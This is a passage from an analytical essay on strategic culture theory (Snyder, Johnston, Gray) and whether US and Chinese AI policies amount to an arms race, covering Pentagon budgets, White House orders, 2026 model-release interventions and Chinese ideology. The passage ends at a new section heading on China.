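# How a state's strategic culture shapes its AI development and the chance of an arms race

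## Strategic culture, arms races and the link between them

Strategic culture is the set of beliefs, assumptions and habits about security and the use of force that a state's decision-makers share and pass on. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain why states of similar power, facing similar dangers, sometimes arm and fight in different ways. States also differ in what they want from artificial intelligence (AI), such as military leadership, economic growth, political control, social welfare and independence from foreign suppliers. These aims may come partly from older ways of thinking about security, and they may affect whether rival states end up in an arms race.

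An arms race is a rivalry in which states quickly build up military capability, each mainly in response to the others. Officials and journalists often use the term for AI competition, especially between the United States and China. It fits AI poorly because private companies do most of the investing and most uses of AI are civilian. In a state-led race, governments would set the goal, direct resources and respond to each other, whereas in a company-led race, firms decide the goal and pace while governments help, regulate or try to catch up.

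### Snyder and the Soviet Union

The term "strategic culture" dates from 1977, when the political scientist Jack Snyder wrote *The Soviet Strategic Culture* for RAND, an American research institute. American planners were then interested in limited nuclear war and assumed that if deterrence failed, both sides would still hold back, choosing targets and weapons that kept the damage down. Snyder (1977) argued that this assumption conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs, which had grown out of a different history and different institutions. Soviet leaders might therefore ignore American notions of mutual restraint.

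The American assumption rested on a style of game theory that treated opponents as interchangeable. Echevarria (2013), in *Strategic Culture*, quotes Snyder's description of these imaginary players as "culture-free and preconception free". Snyder thought real Soviet planners leaned toward limiting damage to their country unilaterally rather than through a tacit bargain with the enemy. The danger was mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival reasons as you do. A Soviet general might mistake a small strike, ordered by an American president as a signal to stop, for the start of a full attack.

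Snyder cautioned that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that even deep beliefs could slowly change with technology and circumstances, and that doctrine was only one influence on what Soviet leaders would do in a crisis, when immediate temptations and constraints might also matter. He spoke of "culture" rather than "policy" because he saw a "semipermanence" in the differences. Echevarria objects that a thing is either temporary or permanent, but this is too strict, since languages, for example, last for centuries while constantly changing. He also argues, more convincingly, that people who look for cultural differences will find them and overlook what rivals have in common, such as wars they fought as allies or an industrial revolution they both experienced.

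Later writers often used the idea without its caveats. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, recounted in a 1995 article that by the early 1980s sweeping generalisations about a Soviet preference for pre-emptive attack were being used to justify more refined American plans for fighting a nuclear war. Snyder criticised such uses in 1990. He had warned against assuming that the enemy is like oneself, and others had used this warning to justify assuming that the enemy is entirely different.

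In his lecture slides *Caveat Emptor*, Johnston (2023) calls the later error "maximum difference imaging" and considers US-China relations especially prone to it. His examples are the American picture of the Chinese as masters of deception and very long-term planning, and the Chinese picture of Americans as bent on hegemony and of themselves as naturally peaceful.

### Gray, Johnston and the problem of testing

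Johnston's larger complaint was about method. Early writers had included both thought and action in "strategic culture", and often geography, technology and ideology too, which left nothing outside culture to serve as a rival explanation. He confined culture to ideas because he wanted a concept that researchers could observe and, in principle, falsify.

Johnston's slides reduce those ideas to three questions about how common conflict is in human affairs, how far one side's gain is the other's loss, and how well violence works. His scale runs from hyper-pacifist leaders, who rate all three low, to hyper-militarist leaders, who rate all three high. The answers should produce a ranking of options, from the use of force to accommodation. Researchers look for the answers in stock metaphors, favourite historical analogies, maxims that nobody bothers to defend ("if you want peace prepare for war")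 and arguments that nobody makes. They do this before comparing the ranking with what the state did and with what other explanations would have predicted. When Johnston applied this method to China under the Ming dynasty, he found two strategic cultures. Officials professed a Confucian ideal of avoiding force, but their decisions followed a harder set of beliefs in which preparing for war, and attacking when strong enough, came first.

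Colin Gray, a strategist who had helped start the literature, thought this separation was a mistake. *Strategic culture as context* (Gray, 1999) defined strategic culture as the lasting ideas, attitudes, traditions, habits of mind and "preferred methods of operation" that a community draws from its history. Citing the Latin root of "context", *contextere* (to weave together), Gray argued that culture surrounds strategic behaviour and is also woven into it, because the people who plan and fight wars were all raised in a particular culture. He wrote that "Germans cannot help but be Germans", even when they must fight in ways they dislike.

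Britain's conduct in the First World War shows the problem with counting behaviour as part of strategic culture. Gray described British strategic culture as overwhelmingly maritime, yet between 1914 and 1918 Britain raised a mass army and fought a huge land war on the European continent. Johnston would count such a case against culture as the explanation of what Britain did, and a researcher would then ask what had outweighed it. Gray still found the culture in how strange the task felt to the British and in how they adapted to it. Had Britain stayed at sea, that too would have been evidence of its maritime culture. If culture includes behaviour and all behaviour is cultural, nothing Britain could have done would have counted against the theory, because the same conduct is both the evidence for the culture and what the culture is used to explain.

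Gray admitted that he and his colleagues had at times appeared "perilously tautological", but replied that critics had mistaken the concept's purpose. Strategic culture explains why Britain found a continental war so much harder to accept than other great powers did, but not why it chose to fight one. Culture is one dimension of strategy among many, alongside economics, geography, technology, chance and the enemy, so calling all behaviour cultural does not make culture the only cause. Gray thought a government could usefully ask what a rival's behaviour means, which is a more modest question than what the rival will do next. He also allowed that it might be better to keep "culture" for ideas and to call the behaviour "style".

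The reply saves the theory by giving up much of its claim to identify causes. Poore (2003), in *What is the context?*, pointed out that if geography or an enemy can push a state to act against its culture, then something outside culture is influencing the state, and culture is not everywhere. Johnston had already made the same point, which he took as an accidental concession. Poore instead wanted to repair Gray's position with "context all the way down", so that material facts have no meaning until a culture gives them one. He also doubted that Johnston could measure a culture, or explain why one of two cultures in a country comes to dominate. Johnston and Gray disagreed less than their tone suggested. In *Strategic cultures revisited*, Johnston (1999) wrote that they both thought strategic cultures matter to how groups think and act about force, and are more than by-products of material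 power.

Part of Gray's British case can be tested. If a state departs from its strategic culture under necessity and then returns to it, researchers should see that culture most clearly once the necessity has passed. Gray reports that after 1918, British writers exaggerated the country's maritime tradition, and much public and expert opinion held that Britain should never again fight a mass war on the continent.

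Scholars still disagree about whether strategic culture includes behaviour. In *Strategic Culture*, Kuznar (2023) offers a definition meant to reflect the view of most scholars. It lists "patterned behaviors" alongside beliefs and assumptions, though Kuznar concedes that the relation between culture and behaviour remains in dispute. For the study of arms races, Johnston's separation of culture from behaviour is the safer choice, because racing is the behaviour that culture is supposed to explain. A writer who infers China's strategic culture from its AI programmes, and then uses that culture to explain the programmes, repeats the circularity in Gray's approach. Evidence for the beliefs has to come from other sources, preferably doctrine, speeches and habits of argument that predate the AI policy.

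Johnston argues that a country can hold several strategic cultures at once. In China he sees a hyper-militarist strand with Maoist and Leninist roots, a more ordinary concern with sovereignty and national interest, and a liberal strand that expects trade and institutions to moderate conflict. Each would suit a different use of AI. He advises writers to describe the type of culture that a country's decision-makers hold at a given time, and to avoid phrases such as "Chinese strategic culture". In 1995 he also suggested that very different societies may share the same hard-headed outlook. If American and Chinese leaders share it, culture could strongly affect their rivalry without explaining any of the differences between them.

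### What counts as an arms race

In an arms race, rival states arm specifically against each other, they build up faster than in ordinary modernisation, and each side's build-up is mainly a response to the other's. The usual examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Two states that both arm quickly are not racing each other if one is trying to satisfy its shipbuilders and the other to deter a third country.

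The best-known attempt to apply this standard to AI is *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, by Paul Scharre (2021) of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Scharre took his definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Wallace defined an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at the same time, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic factors. The states also had to be roughly comparable in strength, with closely linked foreign and defence policies. He put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, possibly reaching 20 or 25%.

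Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry and comparable strength, but they did not meet the one about spending. Bloomberg Government estimated American defence research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of a Pentagon budget of more than $700 billion. Wallace's test concerns growth in spending rather than AI's share of it, but such a small share limits how much AI can add to that growth. Had the Pentagon doubled its AI research spending in a single year, the whole defence budget would have risen by only about 0.7%. Scharre also argued that AI is not a weapon like a missile, and compared it to electricity. He noted that counting private firms' much larger spending would further weaken the case for calling it an arms race, since little of that money buys arms.

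He was judging the spending of his day, and he wrote that it was too small "at least at present". The American figures have since changed. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended $1.07 trillion and called it the largest annual investment of its kind in American history in real terms, though at 3.22% of national output it remains well below the Cold War average. Congress has not enacted that sum. It would mean average growth of roughly 6% a year since 2020, before inflation, which is far below Wallace's threshold. Growth in 2027 alone, however, could well pass 10%. The committee complained that earlier budget requests had not even kept pace with inflation, which suggests that much of the rise would come at the end.

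Little of this money is clearly for AI. *Defense, 2027*, a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, lists $47.2 billion for additional munitions and $35.6 billion for air and missile defence, and its other priorities include drones and defences against them. China is also not the only reason for the spending. The committee cited Russia, Iran and North Korea as well, along with the low stocks of munitions that American operations in 2026 had exposed.

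Autonomous weapons are the most likely exception. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reported in October that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems. That is ten times the figure Scharre used for AI, although building drones is different from researching AI. Added to the Senate's total in one year, it would raise defence spending by nearly 5%, about as much as Wallace expected from all causes together in a normal year. The funding is still only a request, but the organisational changes are further along. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that Hegseth announced the command on 30 September. By early December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous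 Warfare Command*).

So Scharre's point about small sums no longer describes the United States as well as it did, but that does not make the competition an arms race. Wallace's test also requires abnormal growth in Chinese spending in the same years, and evidence that each government is responding to the other. The test may also be becoming less useful for AI. Scharre observed that nobody can count AI systems as they count ships. An army that buys access to a commercial model benefits from research that private investors paid for, so its abilities may grow far faster than its budget. Two such armies could therefore be in an arms race without abnormal growth in their spending.

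Scharre thought states could still be in danger without an arms race. He preferred the term "security dilemma", in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. This can happen at any level of spending. If one side uses machines to make decisions faster than people can, the other may feel forced to automate too, until neither has much control over how a war escalates.

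He also feared that haste would lead militaries to skip tests. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft whose managers, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers. The case is good evidence that deadlines lead to shortcuts, but weaker evidence that rivalry does, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline.

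### Three competitions called "the AI race"

"The AI race" may mean a competition to lead in military AI, to gain economic advantage, or to build the most powerful AI first. Each competition has a different prize, and a government would have to do different things to lead in each.

In military AI, states compete to put AI into weapons, intelligence, planning and logistics. Governments are the customers, so almost by definition they set the goal and pay for it. Whether they respond to each other is an open question. The competition would be a state-led race if, for instance, the Pentagon enlarged its drone programme in response to particular Chinese deployments and the Chinese army then enlarged its own in response. It would be a looser competition if both were copying what worked on recent battlefields or buying what companies happened to offer. The Senate committee gives both kinds of reason,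 citing hostile states and technological change in warfare.

Competition for economic advantage depends largely on diffusion, the spread of existing AI through an economy, government or army, as distinct from building more capable AI. Scharre thought this mattered more in the long run than weapons, citing the industrial revolution as evidence. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per head, while Russia's rose by 7%. In 1790, Europe produced about a quarter of the world's manufactures and China about a third. By 1900, Europe produced 62% and China 6%. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land.

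The comparison shows why a government might treat the adoption of AI as a matter of security. It also shows that such advantages built up slowly, over decades in which manufacturers and investors made most of the decisions. For this competition to be state-led, governments would have to set targets for adoption, back them with public money or law, and revise them in response to a rival's progress. An ordinary industrial policy would not be enough. One country can also gain from AI without another losing. Better diagnosis in Chinese hospitals, for example, does not harm American patients. Countries become rivals here when their leaders care about relative wealth, usually because wealth pays for military power.

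The third competition is to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the mental work people can, or superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans in nearly every field. Some people expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the winner could impose its will on every rival. Anyone who believes this has a reason to hurry that doesn't apply to drones or factory software.

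A race to AGI would be state-led only if governments adopted AGI as their own aim, provided or commanded the computing power and staff, and sped up because they thought another government was doing so. A national programme modelled on the wartime atomic bomb project would be a clear case. Grants for chip factories or a defence contract with an AI company would not be enough, because a government can provide both while the company decides what to build and when. A race that companies began can also become state-led if a government takes control of it.

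Writers often use evidence of one of these competitions to prove another. A request for $50 billion worth of drones is useful evidence about military AI, but it is almost no evidence about whether the American government is trying to build superintelligence. A state may race in one field, compete at an ordinary pace in another and stay out of the third.

### From inherited belief to a rival's response

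If strategic culture does affect whether states race over AI, it must do so through several steps, and each can fail.

The process starts with inherited beliefs about how dangerous the world is, whether force works, and what technology has done for the country's safety in the past. These beliefs influence what leaders want AI for. Leaders who remember losing wars to better-armed foreigners may want it for weapons or for freedom from foreign suppliers, while those who fear unrest at home more than invasion may want it for political control. The state then has to back that purpose with institutions and money, such as a ministry with a target, a military command or a line in the budget. This step is not automatic. In *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) counted two White House directives on AI, issued within two weeks of each other in 2026, among the most ambitious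 in American history, but criticized the funding.

The rival's officials then interpret what they see through their own inherited beliefs. They may mistake a programme meant for factories for preparation for war, or a boast for a plan. The rival may respond by building up in turn, acting in another field, proposing talks or doing nothing. The first state treats whatever the rival does as evidence of how dangerous the world is, so a hostile response can reinforce the beliefs that started the process, even when those beliefs were wrong.

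Johnston's slides list reasons why a state may have a strategic culture that does not explain its actions: organisational routines, domestic opposition, leaders' personalities and the adversary's actions. Any of these can interrupt the sequence from culture to action, so a cultural explanation of an AI arms race needs evidence at every step, not just a resemblance between an old tradition and a new weapon.

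Strategic culture competes with other explanations of how states develop AI. Realists, who explain world politics by the distribution of power, hold that states must match their rivals because no government stands above them, whatever strategic culture their leaders have inherited. Another explanation starts from the scarcity of advanced chips: a state that can get enough of them pushes for the most capable AI, while a state without enough settles for spreading the AI that already exists. In a third, private companies set the pace as they pursue profit, prestige and AGI, and governments adapt to it.

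These explanations lead to different predictions when circumstances change. Suppose a state that has long concentrated on diffusion suddenly obtains all the chips it wants. If it chose diffusion because chips were scarce, it should turn toward AGI fairly soon. If it chose diffusion because of inherited beliefs, it should put most of the new chips to the same uses as before.

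## What the United States wants from AI

American leaders have long believed that the country's security depends on having better technology than its enemies, that private companies should do most of the inventing, and that a rival's technical advance tests the nation's standing. These beliefs predate AI and recur in the main American documents on AI since 2021. They leave open how far the government should lead.

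### Beliefs older than AI

The belief in superior technology took its modern form in the Cold War. The Soviet Union and its allies had more troops and tanks in Europe, and American planners relied first on nuclear weapons and later on precision weapons and stealth aircraft to offset the difference. In 2014 the Pentagon began another such effort, which came to focus on autonomous systems and AI. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who promoted it, later became vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018.

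Concern for national standing is easiest to see in the American reaction to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. It did little except transmit a radio signal, but many Americans took it as a sign that their schools and science had fallen behind. Congress responded with the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which paid for teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages. President Kennedy later chose a moon landing as a contest the United States could win.

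An official who wants a national AI programme can appeal to American tradition as easily as one who wants the government to leave AI to private companies. Companies built much of the equipment for the wartime atomic bomb and the moon landings, but the government set the goals and paid. Computing firms later grew mainly by selling to businesses and households, though military contracts had supported much of the early work.

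### From public investment to private dominance

The NSCAI's *Final Report* of 2021 opened by warning that America's technological predominance, "the backbone of its economic and military power", was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. It said China had "the might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The report called on the government to use AI and invest far more in it "to protect its security, promote its prosperity, and safeguard the future of democracy". It also called for a second National Defense Education Act, a direct reference to the law passed in response to Sputnik.

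The commission wanted the state to play a large role. It proposed a technology council led by the vice president and called for federal spending on non-defence AI research to double each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* adds that the commissioners called a $40 billion investment a "modest down payment" and compared the effort to the interstate highways of the 1950s. They expected federal spending on AI to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies would still do much of the innovating, while public money would pay for research, computing power and data.

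Some of the commissioners came from companies that stood to gain. The chair, Eric Schmidt, had run Google, Safra Catz ran Oracle, and Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business. Their report is good evidence of what officials and executives were willing to say jointly, but readers cannot tell from it whether they were expressing an inherited belief or a commercial interest.

In November 2024 another body that advises Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, went further. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the commission's top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Such systems would be closer to superintelligence than to AGI as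 it is usually defined.

This was an explicit proposal for a state-led race, with a goal, a rival and a role for the Pentagon. But the commission can only advise. It did not propose a specific investment strategy, and it stressed partnerships with companies. The original Manhattan Project also used private contractors, but the government owned the result.

The White House did not take up the idea in its own plan eight months later. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, in which the winner will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, as arguing that the country had to win to remain "the leading economic and military power". In the plan's introduction, the White House looks forward to new drugs,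 materials and sources of energy, and does not mention AGI. It wanted America to have "the most powerful AI systems in the world", but thought the government's job was to "create the conditions where private-sector-led innovation can flourish".

They also compared AI to the space race, which the NSCAI had expressly refused to do. Max Scott, a former American diplomat, thinks the comparison is misleading because the space race had an end point in the moon landing, while AI keeps improving without one. In *Beyond the Space Race*, he also traces the idea of an AI race to "Western notions of winner-takes-all capitalism". This second point is weaker, because the Soviet Union raced to space without being capitalist.

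One of the plan's less noticed recommendations resembles an arms race more than its slogans do. The White House wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to compare regularly how far American and rival security services had adopted AI, and to adjust their own programmes accordingly. If they do, American military adoption will respond directly to that of rivals. However, the recommendation concerns adoption and gives no reason to build AGI sooner.

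### The Pentagon as a customer in a hurry

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, used the strongest racing language. In a strategy dated 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Suppliers would have to make it possible to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and a board meeting monthly could waive any requirement not set by law.

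Hegseth used the phrase "AI arms race", but in the unclassified text he did not name a rival country or describe a rival's programme. He wrote that commercial innovation in the American private sector was fuelling the race, and he measured the department's speed against the companies' release dates. He also put competition above "Centralized Planning" and wanted small teams to compete as they do in the AI industry. The classified annexes may contain more about China, but on the public evidence the Pentagon is trying to keep up with American companies at least as much as with the Chinese army.

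Being a customer gives the government some power over those companies. Hegseth wanted every contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use", so that suppliers' policies could not limit lawful military applications. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a legal and political fight that began in February between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic had tried to negotiate the terms of a contract for classified systems. The government sought to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI signed its own contract. The dispute was about how the armed forces could use existing models, not what either company should build next.

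### Why the push for superintelligence comes from companies

AI companies were pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) long before the US government took an interest in it. The founders of DeepMind, a London company that Google later bought, set out to build it in 2010. OpenAI's founders started their company in 2015 with the same aim, partly because they feared that Google would control AGI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, believing that very powerful AI was coming and that developers who cared about safety should be among those building it. Companies were therefore the first to race for AGI, nearly a decade before a congressional commission proposed a race between states.

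The private sector also invests far more in American AI than the federal government does. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth planned to draw on "the hundreds of billions in private sector capital investment" going into the field.

| Spending | Amount | Share of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI research and development, fiscal year 2020 | $5 billion | 2.5% |
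| Federal non-defence AI research in 2026, as the NSCAI recommended | $32 billion | 16% |
| Autonomous and robotic systems, as Hegseth requested in October 2026 | $50 billion | 25% |

The comparison is rough because the last two federal figures are a recommendation and a request, and much of the private money goes into buildings, chips and power supplies rather than research. But companies train frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, in those buildings. The NSCAI had expected the federal government to eventually spend hundreds of billions on AI, but private investors reached that amount first.

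Private money also affects the pace. Investors expect revenue, so a company has to release models that people will pay for, and each release puts pressure on its competitors. Companies that want faster permits for data centres and fewer rules have a reason to present their own goals as the country's, and talk of a national race can help them do so. The Action Plan offered both. Executives may be sincere about China, but their warnings are weak evidence of what the government would want if they said nothing.

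### Early access and withdrawn models

In 2026 the government began to intervene in the release of frontier models. It was responding to Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April that was unusually good at finding ways to break into computer systems. Trump was due to sign an order on such models on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, attributes this to concerns that Sacks had reportedly raised. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), the president worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead.

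Trump signed a reduced version of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications, decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners with the government. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence.

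Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which governments normally use to keep weapons or sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to Mythos and to Fable, a related model that Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone until 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the government acted because Amazon had reported a way around the model's safeguards. It objects that the government had applied no formal test or agreed threshold.

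Next, on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had planned a general release. It told the government who the partners were. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers this licensing. He argues that the action against Anthropic works as a threat, so no company can safely refuse a request that is officially voluntary. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects to a president deciding alone and in secret. The administration reportedly completed its framework in August without publishing it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes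 a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered.

The White House said it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation, according to a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. In September, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

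The White House is right that the text of the June order does not require a licence, but Conner's account is closer to what happened. One company lost the use of its models for more than two weeks, and another waited for approval before a full release. Under a proper licensing system, both would at least have known the rules in advance.

### The request to pause code-breaking research

In December the New York Times reported that the government had tried to influence AI research as well as the release of models. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises the story, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop work on cryptography and to confine any later work to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

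VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were progressing faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. He also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and he compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

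On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has described the relationship as cooperation that is "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". Since the reported request was private, the public cannot tell whether officials asked for a pause, suggested caution or meant something in between.

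### Control without leadership

These interventions show that the government can delay a model, but none of the strategies since 2025 meets all the conditions for a state-led race to AGI. The government relies on private computing power, and its best-known interventions in 2026 held companies back.

Holding back a release is compatible with racing, since a company can keep building while the NSA studies what it has already built. Early access may even give the government a head start over foreign rivals. A request to stop a line of research is harder to reconcile with racing, unless officials think China would gain more from stealing the results than America would from having them. In that case, rivalry with China would be a reason to slow down. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the intelligence firm Stratfor, argues instead that the new restrictions could slow American innovation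 and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models.

The administration's vocabulary makes its aims look more ambitious than they are. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) records that Trump signed an order in September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "super intelligence". A few days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" intended "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Because the term now covers AI in general, its use is not evidence that the government is trying to build systems that far exceed the best humans. The task force is to coordinate federal efforts and consult companies,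 consumers and religious organisations, a much more limited role than running a Manhattan Project.

The federal effort could become a step toward government direction of AI companies. The NSA now has a formal role in judging frontier models, and an intelligence chief leads the effort. If a future president decided to direct the companies' work, officials would already know much more about it than they did in 2024.

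### Opposition to racing

Americans disagree about whether to race as well as about who should run the race. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill has not become law. Anyone who supports such a ban must think that building superintelligence first would be a danger rather than a victory, which contradicts the 2024 commission's reasoning.

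Some resistance comes from the companies. In the same month, AI companies were talking about pacing the frontier, or controlling how quickly the most capable models advance. Trump said their executives had also signed a voluntary accord, which the Associated Press described as a form of self-policing. The accord challenges company leadership less than the Sanders–Casar bill does, because it leaves the companies in charge of their own pace. Others in the industry want clearer rules from the government. In June, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found some of them "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation".

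State governments have passed their own AI laws, which the White House has treated as an obstacle. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against burdensome state regulation, which the law firm DWT (2025) summarised as an attempt to ensure that the country "wins the AI race". The government used a foreign rival as an argument in its dispute with the states.

Both sides of the argument over the June order largely shared a belief in technological superiority. Opponents of the order feared that government review would make America lose its lead, while supporters feared that unreviewed models would expose American networks to attack. The shared belief narrowed the range of acceptable arguments but did not settle the dispute, because both sides could claim to be protecting the nation's strength. Trump moved from one side to the other in less than two weeks.

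### What a change of administration altered

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the Action Plan says foreshadowed "an onerous regulatory regime". The tone also changed. In 2021 the NSCAI wanted to earn "justified confidence" in military AI through testing, and to compete in the name of democracy. By 2026 Hegseth listed testing and certification among possible "blockers", and "dominance" had become the usual word for the goal.

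Other policies continued from the Biden administration to the Trump administration. The NSCAI had advised staying at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and coordinating export controls on the equipment used to make them. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on advanced chips in 2022, and in 2025 the Trump White House planned to enforce them more strictly and close loopholes. Both administrations also left the building of frontier models to private companies. Strategic culture could explain this continuity, but so could realism, since China was the main technological rival under both presidents. The reliance on companies is harder for realists to explain, because a state that only wanted to match a rival could have chosen a government program like the Manhattan Project.

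Even government review came back in June 2026, under a voluntary scheme that, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) points out, closely resembles the mandatory one Trump had revoked about sixteen months earlier. Conner thinks that Biden's requirements were small compared with what has replaced them. The reversal came after a private company, for its own reasons, built a model whose abilities alarmed the officials who had promised to leave such companies alone. No election or change in Chinese policy caused the reversal.

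## What the Chinese state wants from AI

The Chinese government mainly wants AI to make its existing economy more productive. It also wants to build AI without depending on foreign suppliers, and to prevent AI from weakening the Communist Party's hold on power. Unlike the American government, it publishes targets for how widely the country should use AI, and it expects provinces, cities and companies to work towards them.

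### Inherited beliefs and Xi's additions

Marxists hold that a society's productive forces, meaning its tools, skills and knowledge, shape how people organise work and property, and eventually politics. A party that claims to be leading a country towards socialism therefore has to keep raising its productive power. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, credits Deng Xiaoping, who led China from 1978, with the insight that technology was a productive force in itself. Deng made science the driver of his programme to modernise agriculture, industry and defence. The State Council, China's cabinet, still used this vocabulary in August 2025, when it promised a "revolutionary leap in productivity and profound changes in production relations" in its directive on AI Plus, the programme for applying AI across the economy and society (English translation by Geopolitechs, a blog on Chinese technology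 policy).

The belief that science can restore the nation is older than the Party. From the Opium War of 1839–42 until 1945, foreign powers with better weapons repeatedly defeated China and took ports and territory, and many Chinese reformers blamed the country's weakness in science. Bequelin traces China's approach to AI partly to the role of science in "rescuing the country from foreign aggression and internal collapse". But the belief has not always guided policy. Mao Zedong promised in 1957 to overtake Britain, then ran campaigns that persecuted scientists and closed schools and universities. Deng's government revived it. A station on the underground line that Beijing opened in 1984 had a mural of paper, printing, the compass and gunpowder, inventions that Chinese schoolchildren learn to be proud of.

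Self-reliance was one of Mao's slogans, and it became more important after the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers in 1960. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and launched a satellite in 1970 by concentrating scarce scientists and money on a few state projects. Xi Jinping wants to revive this method in a modern form. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, that China should use its "new system for mobilizing resources nationwide" to develop AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). He also called for self-reliance and a focus on applications.

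The demand for Party control also predates Xi. Deng let private business grow, but in 1979 he laid down four principles, now in the constitution, that rule out any challenge to the Party's monopoly on power.

Xi has mostly reformulated existing ideas. In 2023 he introduced "new quality productive forces", meaning growth from advanced technology rather than from more labour, property and construction. His "holistic approach to national security", introduced in 2014, extended the concept of security to the economy, culture, technology and data, which gave the security services a say in fields such as AI. In *习近平关于人工智能重要论述的形成逻辑、核心要义及实践方略* (2024), Yang Xiujun, a professor of Marxism at Shanghai University, presents Xi's statements on AI as both inheriting and renewing the Marxist view of science.

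A Party scholar has an incentive to find such continuity, but independent evidence supports it here. Deng's policies predate China's AI programmes by decades, so using them as evidence avoids the circularity that Johnston criticised. It is less clear how much of this Marxism explains. Bequelin notes that China broadly followed Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan in moving from simple exports to advanced industry, and none of those governments was Marxist. Marxism may have supplied the language for a goal that any ambitious country would have had if it industrialised late.

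### From the 2017 plan to AI Plus

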